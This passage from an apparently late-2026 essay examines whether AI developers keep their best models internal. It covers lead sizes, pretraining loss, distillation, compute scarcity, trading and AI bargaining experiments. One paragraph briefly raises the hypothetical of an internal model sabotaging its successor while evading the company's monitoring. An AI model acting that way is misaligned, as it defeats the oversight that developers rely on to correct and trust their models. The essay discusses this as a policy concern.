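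The seven-week estimate could easily be wrong. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the recent pace of improvement is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the same 4.1 points would have taken more than three months. The scores are uncertain too. On the original version of the index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.07, with a range of 153.04 to 157.24, which is about as wide as the gap between Model 4 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic's scores may be more precise, because it has far more test results for its own models.

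Two other unreleased models differed from public ones of the same date by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. dprkay also guesses that Model 4 belongs to the Mythos line. Anthropic began selling Fable 5.2, a new model in that line, on November 9. If Model 4 is Fable 5.2, the public waited only weeks for it.

There is also direct evidence that developers do important work with models before releasing them. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. This confirms that OpenAI had a head start but doesn't show how large it was, because nobody has reported trying the best public model of the time on the same problems, with the same experts and the same amount of compute.

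Compute may matter more than the choice of model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who wrote that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. Wildeford gave no source, and the number is clearly rough. But even if it is a hundred times too high, a developer's staff could make a hundred attempts at a problem with the same model for every one a customer makes.

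### What a lag in months is worth

If a capability doubles every *d* months, a follower *g* months behind trails the leader by a factor of 2^(g/d). A three-month lag means a factor of 1.19 if the capability doubles once a year, and a factor of 2 if it doubles every three months.

| Doubling time | Two months behind | Three months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.41 |
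| 7 months | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.81 |
| 3.5 months | 1.49 | 1.81 | 3.28 |
| 3 months | 1.59 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

METR estimated in May that internal models were two months ahead of public ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind, and Ergo about six. The middle rows use estimates of how quickly METR's "time horizon" grows. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling about every 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. At the slower pace, a company with a two-month lead could give its AI tasks 22% longer than its rivals could, and at the faster pace, 49% longer.

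The fastest doubling in the table comes from research on AI. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent always ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

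A follower on the same trend would be at 1.15 times the best expert with a three-month lag, and at about 0.58 times with a six-month lag. The leader could let AI choose its experiments, while a follower six months behind would still do better to have its best people choose them. A modest lag can matter a great deal when only the leader has passed such a threshold.

This calculation is uncertain because the trend covers less than a year and only eight tasks, and nobody has shown that open-weight or internal models follow it. Choosing experiments well is also only one part of research, so a company whose AI is twice as efficient at it will not necessarily make discoveries twice as fast. The figure means very little for an insurer, because if two models both process a claim correctly, the insurer gains nothing from using the one that is better at designing experiments.

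### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November, OpenAI published a measure of progress that includes a model it has not released. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models predict text they did not see in training. A base model is the result of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further to improve its reasoning and ability to follow instructions, using methods that include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes the measure as a basis for shared safety limits.

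Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, averaged over every token in the test text. A token given a probability of 25% contributes 1.39 and one given 50% contributes 0.69, so a lower loss means better prediction.

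*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on OpenAI's own code. Until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February, it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a new model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. A two-month lead therefore now means a gap in loss roughly seven times as large as before.

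Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their trend. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2, the newest public model in the data. So OpenAI has a base model that predicts its code better than any model it sells.

Pretraining loss does not show how much more useful a company's internal model is than its public one. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A company could therefore have a large internal lead that does not appear in its loss figures.

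The sudden change in pace may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, and a two-month lead will be worth less. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test text.

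Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers hypothesized in a December 5 note that the discrepancy may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer.

The record also can't be used to rank companies. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But companies divide text into tokens differently and measure loss on different test texts, so a company with a lower loss doesn't necessarily have the better model.

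### Many buyers do not want the strongest model

A lead matters less when customers don't care about it, as many don't. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* describes this loss of interest among programmers, who were early and heavy users of the strongest models. Kan and colleagues write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

The price differences are large. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists the model at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, five times the median for comparable models. Alderson finds that hosting companies generally offer open-weight models for less than a tenth of what frontier models cost per token. One such company, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, which according to Cloutier and colleagues is twice what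 OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks' lead because OpenAI's figure is months older, but it shows that open models are now heavily used.

Speed can also matter more than quality. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many engineers at SemiAnalysis were willing to give up a little quality to keep that mode. They accepted six times the price for answers 2.5 times as fast. Both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor completed most everyday tasks, so the engineers' complaints were mainly about style and design.

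This evidence is about ordinary work, and the engineers at one firm are a small sample. Kan and colleagues still rate Astra and Fable as decisively ahead on hard problems, and suspect that most people who praise weaker models online don't work on problems hard enough to reveal the difference. That lead may matter a lot to a company looking for an unknown software flaw or a new drug, even if a company answering customer emails would never notice it.

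### What outsiders cannot measure

The people with the best data have good commercial reasons to keep it private. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, but the published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledged the same problem when he published OpenAI's loss figures, which give competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

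A developer's public and private accounts can also differ. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had "not yet" doubled the speed of its research, while in the private version it gave a central estimate just below a doubling and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. After reading the private version and other unpublished data, METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

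Even an outside evaluator depends heavily on the developer. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 for its preliminary assessment. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before publication. Other developers have not published a comparable inside study, so most of what outsiders know about internal models since the summer concerns Anthropic.

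Some of the gap would be hard to measure even with full access. An evaluator would need to know which model staff have, which safeguards they can switch off and how much compute they can use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models are getting harder to measure. Once a public model gets a perfect score on a test, as GPT-6 Astra has on ExploitBench, the test can't show that an internal model is better, even if it is far more dangerous.

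## Why would a company keep its best model instead of selling it?

A developer that keeps its best model to itself gives up the money customers would pay for it. In 2026, developers delayed or restricted models mainly because of security and government pressure, and most of the delays lasted weeks. A company would need a stronger reason to stop selling its best model permanently, most plausibly that it could earn more by using the model than by selling it. That could be true in a few businesses, such as financial trading, but developers have mostly used unreleased models to speed up their own research and products, and have then sold the models anyway.

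The risks of misuse and copying, along with government pressure, give a developer reasons not to sell its best model. Compute is also scarce, and the developer may earn more by using it to run the model for itself than to serve customers.

### Misuse

In May 2026, a month after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Cut Off* that access to frontier models would soon be scarce and selective. His first reason is the risk of misuse. If a new model can help someone plan a cyberattack or design a biological weapon, the developer can give it first to defenders, then to trusted customers, and to everyone else perhaps only once a better model exists.

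A model's dangerous abilities are a reason to delay a sale or add safeguards, but not usually a reason to stop selling. Most customers have no use for those abilities, so a developer can block them and sell the rest, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.2. The motive to withhold a model is much stronger if the safeguards don't work. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that people at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Outsiders might then benefit from those models only through products for particular fields, such as science or office work.

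A model that is too dangerous to sell may also be too dangerous for the company to use itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that if a company's monitoring can't catch a model helping a user to build a weapon, it can't be trusted to catch the model sabotaging its own successor. This is a strong reply to the worry that a model will misbehave by itself, but a weaker one to the worry about malicious users, because a company can vet a few thousand employees much more easily than the public.

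Safety restrictions can also give a developer a commercial advantage, whatever its motive for imposing them. *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？* (龙玥) relays August reporting by The Information that Anthropic and OpenAI don't have to apply the restrictions they place on customers, such as Fable's limits on cybersecurity work, in their own applications. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), concluded that a company that has the best model and wants AI to slow down should make sure its own staff can't use it.

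### Copying

Distillation shortens the time a developer has to recover its costs. Leicht estimated that the companies that benefit from it, such as DeepSeek, were six to nine months behind the frontier. Leicht doubted that a developer could earn back its research spending in the six months before somebody copied its model.

Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop. To recover that cost before a cheap copy appears, it has to earn $500 million a month above its running costs if the copy takes twelve months, $1 billion a month if it takes six, and $2 billion a month if it takes three. The best open-weight model is now about three months behind the best public one, although distillation explains only part of how followers keep up.

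Copies also make misuse harder to prevent. In its August risk report, quoted by 龙玥, Anthropic warned that a distilled model could inherit the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

Withholding the model protects it from this kind of copying, but the developer then earns nothing from selling it. The risk of distillation is therefore a reason to withhold the model only if the developer can make money from it in another way. A developer can also take milder steps, such as checking who its customers are and watching for suspicious use. Leicht expected these steps to become common, but a former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely was basically impossible. Three of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues doubted that companies could keep an advantage even with an internal model, because employees change jobs, spies steal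 secrets and rivals make the same discoveries.

### Scarce compute

A software company can supply one more copy of a word processor at almost no cost, whereas an AI company needs chips for every answer. Leicht therefore thinks new customers have much less bargaining power with AI companies than they had with software companies. Anthropic was so short of compute in the spring that it looked for capacity in a data centre owned by its rival xAI. One commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) thought Anthropic probably could not have served Mythos Preview to the public even if it had wanted to.

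Falling prices mainly help companies that are content with last year's capability. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that a given level of capability gets about ten times cheaper every year. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3 cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. But a company that needs the newest model to keep up with its competitors may have to pay as much as the best model cost last year, or more.

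Leicht expected the newest model to cost more, and wrote that a second Mythos would not be cheaper than the first. That prediction has been wrong so far. Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did in April. Leicht's distinction is still correct, because the newest model won't necessarily get cheaper, and a customer's bill can rise while the price per token falls if newer models do longer jobs with more tokens.

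A shortage also doesn't by itself explain why a company would stop selling, because it could raise its prices instead. It should withhold the model only if its own use of the chips is worth more than any customer would pay. AI research may be such a use. Ten of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues raised this trade-off, and one suggested that $100,000 of compute might produce as much as $1 million spent on AI researchers' salaries. If so, a customer would have to offer ten times the cost of the compute to get it.

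OpenAI's staff already use a lot of AI. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites the company's report that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human working day by mid-August. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. That is a lot for one employee, but not yet enough to show that internal use is crowding out customers.

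### Government pressure

Governments can restrict a model even when its developer would rather sell it. Leicht gives three reasons why the US government might want to. It may not trust developers to keep dangerous models away from criminals and hostile states. Its intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret so they can exploit them, and they would like to know which of these a new model can find before everyone repairs them. It could also use control over access as leverage in unrelated negotiations, such as those over trade. Leicht also suggests that the government might let American companies buy first, leaving foreign customers only the remaining capacity.

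The first reason was enough to cause the June restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 within weeks of Leicht's essay, but both restrictions ended for the public within three weeks. Leicht had expected most people to get unlimited access to a model only after the next generation was itself under restricted access, which hasn't become the norm.

Governments may also try to stop companies from keeping their best models to themselves. Seven of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues thought the state might prevent companies from doing this with AI that can do research, and one expected the FBI to raid a company that tried. Competition law is another obstacle. According to 龙玥, Anthropic would face a large antitrust investigation if it used its lead in selling model access to shut out competitors.

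Patel describes how secrecy could become more attractive to companies even if no official asked for it. If each new public model clearly threatened another group of workers, companies might fear that the next release would provoke a political reaction, and might find it easier to continue their research in private.

### Earning more by using the model

The remaining motive arises because some advantages lose value when more people have them. It matters most for the scenario because it would remain even after safeguards improved or more chips arrived.

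Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model makes a new product possible and that buyers will pay a price of P = 100 − Q when firms sell Q units in total. The product costs nothing to make, and each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given. If *n* firms have the model, each sells 100/(*n* + 1) units at a price of 100/(*n* + 1) and earns (100/(*n* + 1))².

| Firms with the model | Price | Each firm earns | All firms together | Buyers' gain |
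|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 278 | 1,389 | 3,472 |

The firms in this example earn rent, which is income above what competition would allow. This rent shrinks as more firms get the model, because competition lowers the price. The buyers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay, and it grows by more than the firms lose. Wide access is therefore better for society as a whole in this example, but worse for whoever had the model first.

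Now suppose the developer is the only firm with the model and a competitor asks to buy access. The competitor would earn 1,111, so it would pay no more than that. But selling it access would cut the developer's own earnings from 2,500 to 1,111, a loss of 1,389. No price suits both, so the developer keeps the model to itself.

However, the developer doesn't have to make the product itself. It could sell access to a single firm, which would earn 2,500 and could pay up to that amount. It could also sell to all five firms and charge them 40 for each unit they produce. Each firm would then sell 10 units at a price of 50. The developer would collect 2,000 from the charges and could take the firms' combined remaining profit of 500 as an access fee, for the same total of 2,500. The calculation is therefore a reason not to sell cheaply to many competitors, but it favors using the model in-house only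 if the developer can't arrange an exclusive sale or a suitable charge.

### Would trading pay better than selling?

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, applies this reasoning to financial markets. A trader who buys an underpriced stock pushes its price up, which leaves less profit for the next trader. The essay assumes a sharper loss than the illustration does, with the total value of an edge inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it. Two firms would then split 1,250 instead of 2,222.

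Trading also suits the argument because developers charge by the token. A trader might use as many tokens to find a trade worth a million dollars as a clerk uses to sort emails. The developer can't easily tell them apart, and if it raised the price for everyone, the clerk's employer would switch to a cheaper model. By trading for itself, the developer could keep the full value of the trade.

The essay puts the trading industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year. Jane Street, a trading firm in New York, made $39.6 billion in net trading revenue in 2025, according to *美国版“幻方量化”，没做DeepSeek，但押注Anthropic爆赚50倍* (桦林舞王, 2026). Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). To replace all of that, Anthropic would have to win about a third of the industry's net trading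 revenue. To match only its profit, which is about $7.4 billion a year at its adjusted operating margin of 11%, it would need less than 4%, not counting the costs of trading.

Nobody has shown that a better language model can win even that much. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha in which ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result so far. But a trader earns nothing from a correct forecast if the share price already reflects it. Traders usually test a strategy on past data, which doesn't work well for language models because their training data may include what happened next.

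A trading business can lose a great deal of money very quickly, unlike a business that sells tokens. Duprey (2026) reports in *AI-Driven Hedge Fund Spends $49,315 a Day On Claude* that the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which spends about $18 million a year on Claude, lost 65% in one quarter. The loss is weak evidence of Claude's skill, because the fund had bet heavily on companies involved in the AI build-out and would have been exposed to a fall in their shares whatever software it used.

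Established traders also have private data that AI companies lack. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab adapted an open-weight model to judge financial documents. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* reports that the adapted model beat the strongest general models, at a fraction of the cost, because the right answers depended on the judgement of Bridgewater's investors and had never been public. The two companies ran the evaluation themselves and had an interest in the result, but if the result is right, a weaker model with private data can beat a frontier model without it, at least on this task.

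AI companies have so far chosen to work with traders. Anthropic is building an AI risk analyst with the hedge fund Millennium, according to 金融界's *千亿美元级对冲基金入局AI* (2026), and has formed a partnership with ExodusPoint, according to Hedgeweek's *ExodusPoint partners with Anthropic*. The essay counts such partnerships as early evidence for its prediction. But Millennium and ExodusPoint compete with each other, and by the essay's reasoning, any edge they both get from Anthropic's models will be worth less than if only one of them had it. The essay also mentions, without evidence, rumours that Safe Superintelligence, an AI company with no products on sale, uses its own models to trade.

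### Reasons to sell

The most obvious reason to sell a model is money. Other companies pay by usage to build the developer's model into their own software through an API. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion at the start of 2026 to $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and API sales are a core part of it. The company has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, according to Mowshowitz, and has $131 billion on hand. It doesn't have to pay everything at once, but $800 billion is about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. A company with such commitments can't easily stop serving its customers while it learns to trade shares or develop drugs.

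The forum essay assumed instead that the companies would run short of investors' money while selling tokens at a loss, which would force them to find more profitable uses for their models. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, so it isn't under that pressure now.

Competition is another reason to sell, because withholding a model achieves little if another company sells an equally good one. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* estimates that five, six or seven developers may now be near the top, where people once expected one or two. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that open-weight models already match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American companies have moved work to Chinese models to save money.

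It is hard for AI companies to exploit customers who can switch to another model. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, had a gross margin of about 50%, but by June the cost of AI models had pushed it down to minus 50%, meaning Harvey spent $150 to deliver every $100 of sales. Its margin became positive again after it built its own model on Kimi K3, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). Harvey could have made the same move if Anthropic or OpenAI had refused to sell to it.

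But competition also makes selling less attractive. In October, Meta released a closed frontier model and, three days later, gave away the weights of another. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models limit what everyone else can charge even if few customers use them. As the amount a developer can earn from selling tokens falls, it has more to gain from products that are harder to copy.

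Investors usually want growth, and sales are the simplest way to show it. One start-up founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and that holding a model back is expensive. Ten of the 25 interviews included a version of this argument. It applies less to Anthropic than to most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the company must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a public mission. Investors who object to withholding a model can sell their shares, but they can't outvote the founders.

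Some investors may even prefer that a company keep its best model to itself. Mowshowitz reads the same filing as a plan to use AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Patel thinks the leading companies expect far more revenue from reaching superintelligence first than from selling a little more of today's AI. A public release takes work that the companies' research doesn't need, such as building safeguards, preparing cloud partners and training the model to make good slides. If a company believes that a few months' lead in research will decide everything, it has a reason to skip that work.

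A developer that sells its model also learns what the model can't do. When the hedge fund Balyasny adopted GPT-5.4, OpenAI sent teams to watch how its investors used the system and where it performed poorly. A developer that kept the model for itself would have to hire investors to learn the same things. But middlemen can capture some of this knowledge. According to the forum essay, the company behind Cursor, a coding tool that runs on other companies' models, sees which changes programmers accept and trains its own models on that information. A developer learns more from customers who use its own products than from those who use its model through another company's product.

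Customers must also spend money to make a model useful, and they will spend less if they expect to lose access to it. A hospital won't spend two years fitting a model into its records system if the supplier may reserve the next version for its own clinics. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyzes this choice over two periods, with an established developer, a customer that adapts that developer's model, and a new developer that arrives later. The customer's investment depends partly on the established developer's terms.

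Finally, AI companies know little about most industries. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that developers have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI" and would gain more by trading with other companies than by trying to automate everything themselves. A better model also wouldn't give an AI company the licence, capital reserves and decades of claims data that an insurer needs, or the patients that a drug company needs for its trials.

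### When does each choice pay?

Big Technology argues that whether a company keeps or sells its best model depends on how many rivals it has and how large its lead over them is. The first three rows below follow that argument, and the other two follow from the calculation above and from the value of compute in research.

| Situation | What pays best |
|---|---|
| One or two developers are far ahead of everyone else | Sell access at a high price |
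| Several developers are about equal | Sell products built on the models |
| One developer has a narrow lead | Keep the best model for its own products until rivals catch up |
| An advantage loses value when shared, and the developer can enter the business easily | Use the model alone, or sell it to one firm |
| Compute is scarce, and the model speeds up AI research more than customers will pay for | Use the model for research first |

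Big Technology places OpenAI and Anthropic in the third row, with a narrow lead. Even in that row, withholding a model is profitable only if the company can turn its lead into a lasting advantage before rivals catch up. A two-month lead may be long enough to launch a better coding tool and win customers who then stay. It is very short in medicine, where a drug discovered with an unreleased model still needs years of trials, and rivals will have equally good models long before the first sale. In trading, the lead could bring immediate profits, but only while it lasted.

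The two companies' leaders may not choose the most profitable option. In an interview cited by Big Technology, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman rejected the idea of hoarding the technology, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands." He also had a commercial reason to say so, because customers who feared losing access would look for another supplier.

### What companies did in 2026

OpenAI provides the clearest case of a company profiting from an unreleased model. In September, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding product Codex, wrote that GPT-6 Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had risen so much that OpenAI moved some launches planned for mid-2027 forward to its 2026 developer conference. Liberty, who quotes the post, adds that OpenAI's models also helped design its Jalapeño chip. Sottiaux was promoting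 a product and gave no measurements. If OpenAI did gain about six months on some projects, that would be worth far more than a few weeks of lost sales, but it still put Astra on general sale.

Anthropic now competes with some of the companies it sells to. Canva uses Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's design software competes with Canva's core product. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described the same conflict in June, after Anthropic introduced tools for particular industries. When Anthropic filed to go public, it told investors that it may compete with companies that build applications in "select categories", according to Tech.eu's *Anthropic says may compete with application layer startups from “time to time”* (2026).

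The forum essay notes that Anthropic has also entered drug research by buying Coefficient Bio, a company that could help it discover drugs. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) argues that smaller AI companies in the field have only a short time to show that they offer something the big developers can't build or buy. The purchase gave Anthropic some of the expertise it lacked, so lack of expertise may be a lower barrier for a developer with $131 billion than it was for the researchers interviewed in 2025.

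None of these cases shows a developer refusing to sell a model in order to protect its own product. Some investors have warned start-ups that Anthropic might do this, according to 龙玥, and Harvey and Cursor have responded by training their own models. A developer can also gain an advantage while still selling the model. It can build its product with the new model for two months, then launch the product on the day the model goes on sale, when its customers can only start building with it.

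## Would the holders of the best models win whole markets?

The holders of the best models could win some markets, most plausibly those where nearly all the work is mental and no rival has a model nearly as good. Experiments show that a stronger model can get its user a better price in a single deal. Nobody has yet shown that a company with the best model took a market from competitors that used the next-best one. Large companies may gain from AI even without the best model, because they have more money, data and work to automate.

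### A market run by AI agents

The most direct evidence on single deals comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long experiment in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task without asking for approval at each step.) In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system, and the employees couldn't intervene.

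Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Participants learned only at the end how the markets differed and which one was real. The real market used only Opus and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then brought in the goods, including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

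Opus users completed about two more deals than Haiku users, a large difference given that the average participant in the real market took part in 5.4. They also got better prices. Using the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, Anthropic estimated that Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers for the same item, while Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the mean price, which was about $20; the median was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

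Other results are weaker. An item offered by Opus was about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but that difference could be due to chance. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the item-by-item estimate, probably in part because the two groups of buyers bought different items.

The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Competition protects customers only if they can tell when a supplier serves them badly, and someone who doesn't know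 that a better agent would have got $65 for the bike has no reason to change agents.

Participants couldn't make up for a weak model with better instructions, either. Some told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no statistically significant effect on what they sold, earned or paid.

The participants were colleagues who had volunteered, were spending the company's money on cheap second-hand goods, and in some cases had asked their agents to be nice. Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot and notes that companies would face much more adversarial conditions. The experiment also compared the largest and smallest models in one family, but the access gaps of late 2026 are mostly between models a few weeks or months apart, which may bargain about equally well. Because a better price for the seller is a worse one for the buyer, Opus's advantage in bargaining would largely cancel out if everybody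 used it.

### The best bargainer is not always the richest

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested a wider range of models in simulated sales of real electronics, vehicles and property. Nine models each played buyer and seller against all the others, with up to 30 rounds of bargaining per sale. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and asked what happened when only one side used it.

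| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Price, compared with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 6.9% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 14.1% lower |

A weak model cost sellers much more than buyers. By Zhu and colleagues' figures, a small supplier selling to a large retailer would have more to lose than the shoppers they worry about, who bargain with large merchants using small models on their phones. The percentages compare average payments across the 39 sales that every pairing completed, so one expensive house affects them far more than a phone does.

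OpenAI's o3 defended its prices best as a seller and won the largest discounts as a buyer, but it closed too few deals to earn the most. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the largest total profits, at 13.3 and 12 times GPT-3.5's. A company that wants to take over a market needs many customers, and an agent that insists on the best price in every deal can drive them away.

Some of the weak models' losses came from plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in under 2%. Some weak models acting as buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. A user can avoid such losses with any model that reliably follows instructions, even if it isn't the best one.

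Both experiments gave each side a single agent, and a large company could run thousands. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, therefore separate three kinds of advantage:

- **Availability** is whether someone can get an agent at all, and whether they can afford it and know how to use it.
- **Quality** includes reasoning ability, speed, reliability and temperament. It also includes access to tools, because an agent connected to a supplier's ordering system can place an order, while one without that connection can only recommend it.
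- **Quantity** is how many agents someone can run at once.

Having more agents can make up for having a weaker model. A retailer with a public model and a thousand agents could ask every supplier in the country for a quote, while a rival with a better model and ten agents could approach only a few. Rationing a model by quota, as developers do now, can therefore create inequality even between customers who have the same model. But Sharp and colleagues cite research finding that extra agents help much less when they are all alike, because they keep producing the same work.

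### From a better deal to a captured market

A small advantage in each deal could matter a lot to a company with thin margins. Suppose a retailer sells goods for $100, pays its suppliers $70, spends $27 on everything else and keeps $3 as profit. If its agents got the goods for 7% less, about what DeepSeek-R1 achieved against the better of the weak sellers, it would save $4.90 and its profit would rise to $7.90. It could instead cut its prices by almost 5%, undercutting every other shop while earning as much as before.

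This works only if the retailer negotiates all its purchases, its suppliers keep using much weaker models and its competitors can't get the same discount. A supplier that lost 7% of its revenue would have a strong reason to buy a better agent, as would the retailer's competitors, and they could all do so if the better model were on sale. If it weren't, the retailer would still have to keep its advantage long enough for shoppers to change their habits, and then keep those shoppers after its competitors caught up.

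There is no evidence that an advantage in single deals leads to a lasting gain in market share. Neither experiment had companies that grew, rivals that responded or customers who could leave. A convincing test would follow competing firms in one industry for several years, record which models each used, and check whether better models caused some firms to take customers from the others. Luck and brand would complicate the comparison, and so would money, because rich companies buy better models and also have other advantages.

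### Who knows best, headquarters or the shop manager?

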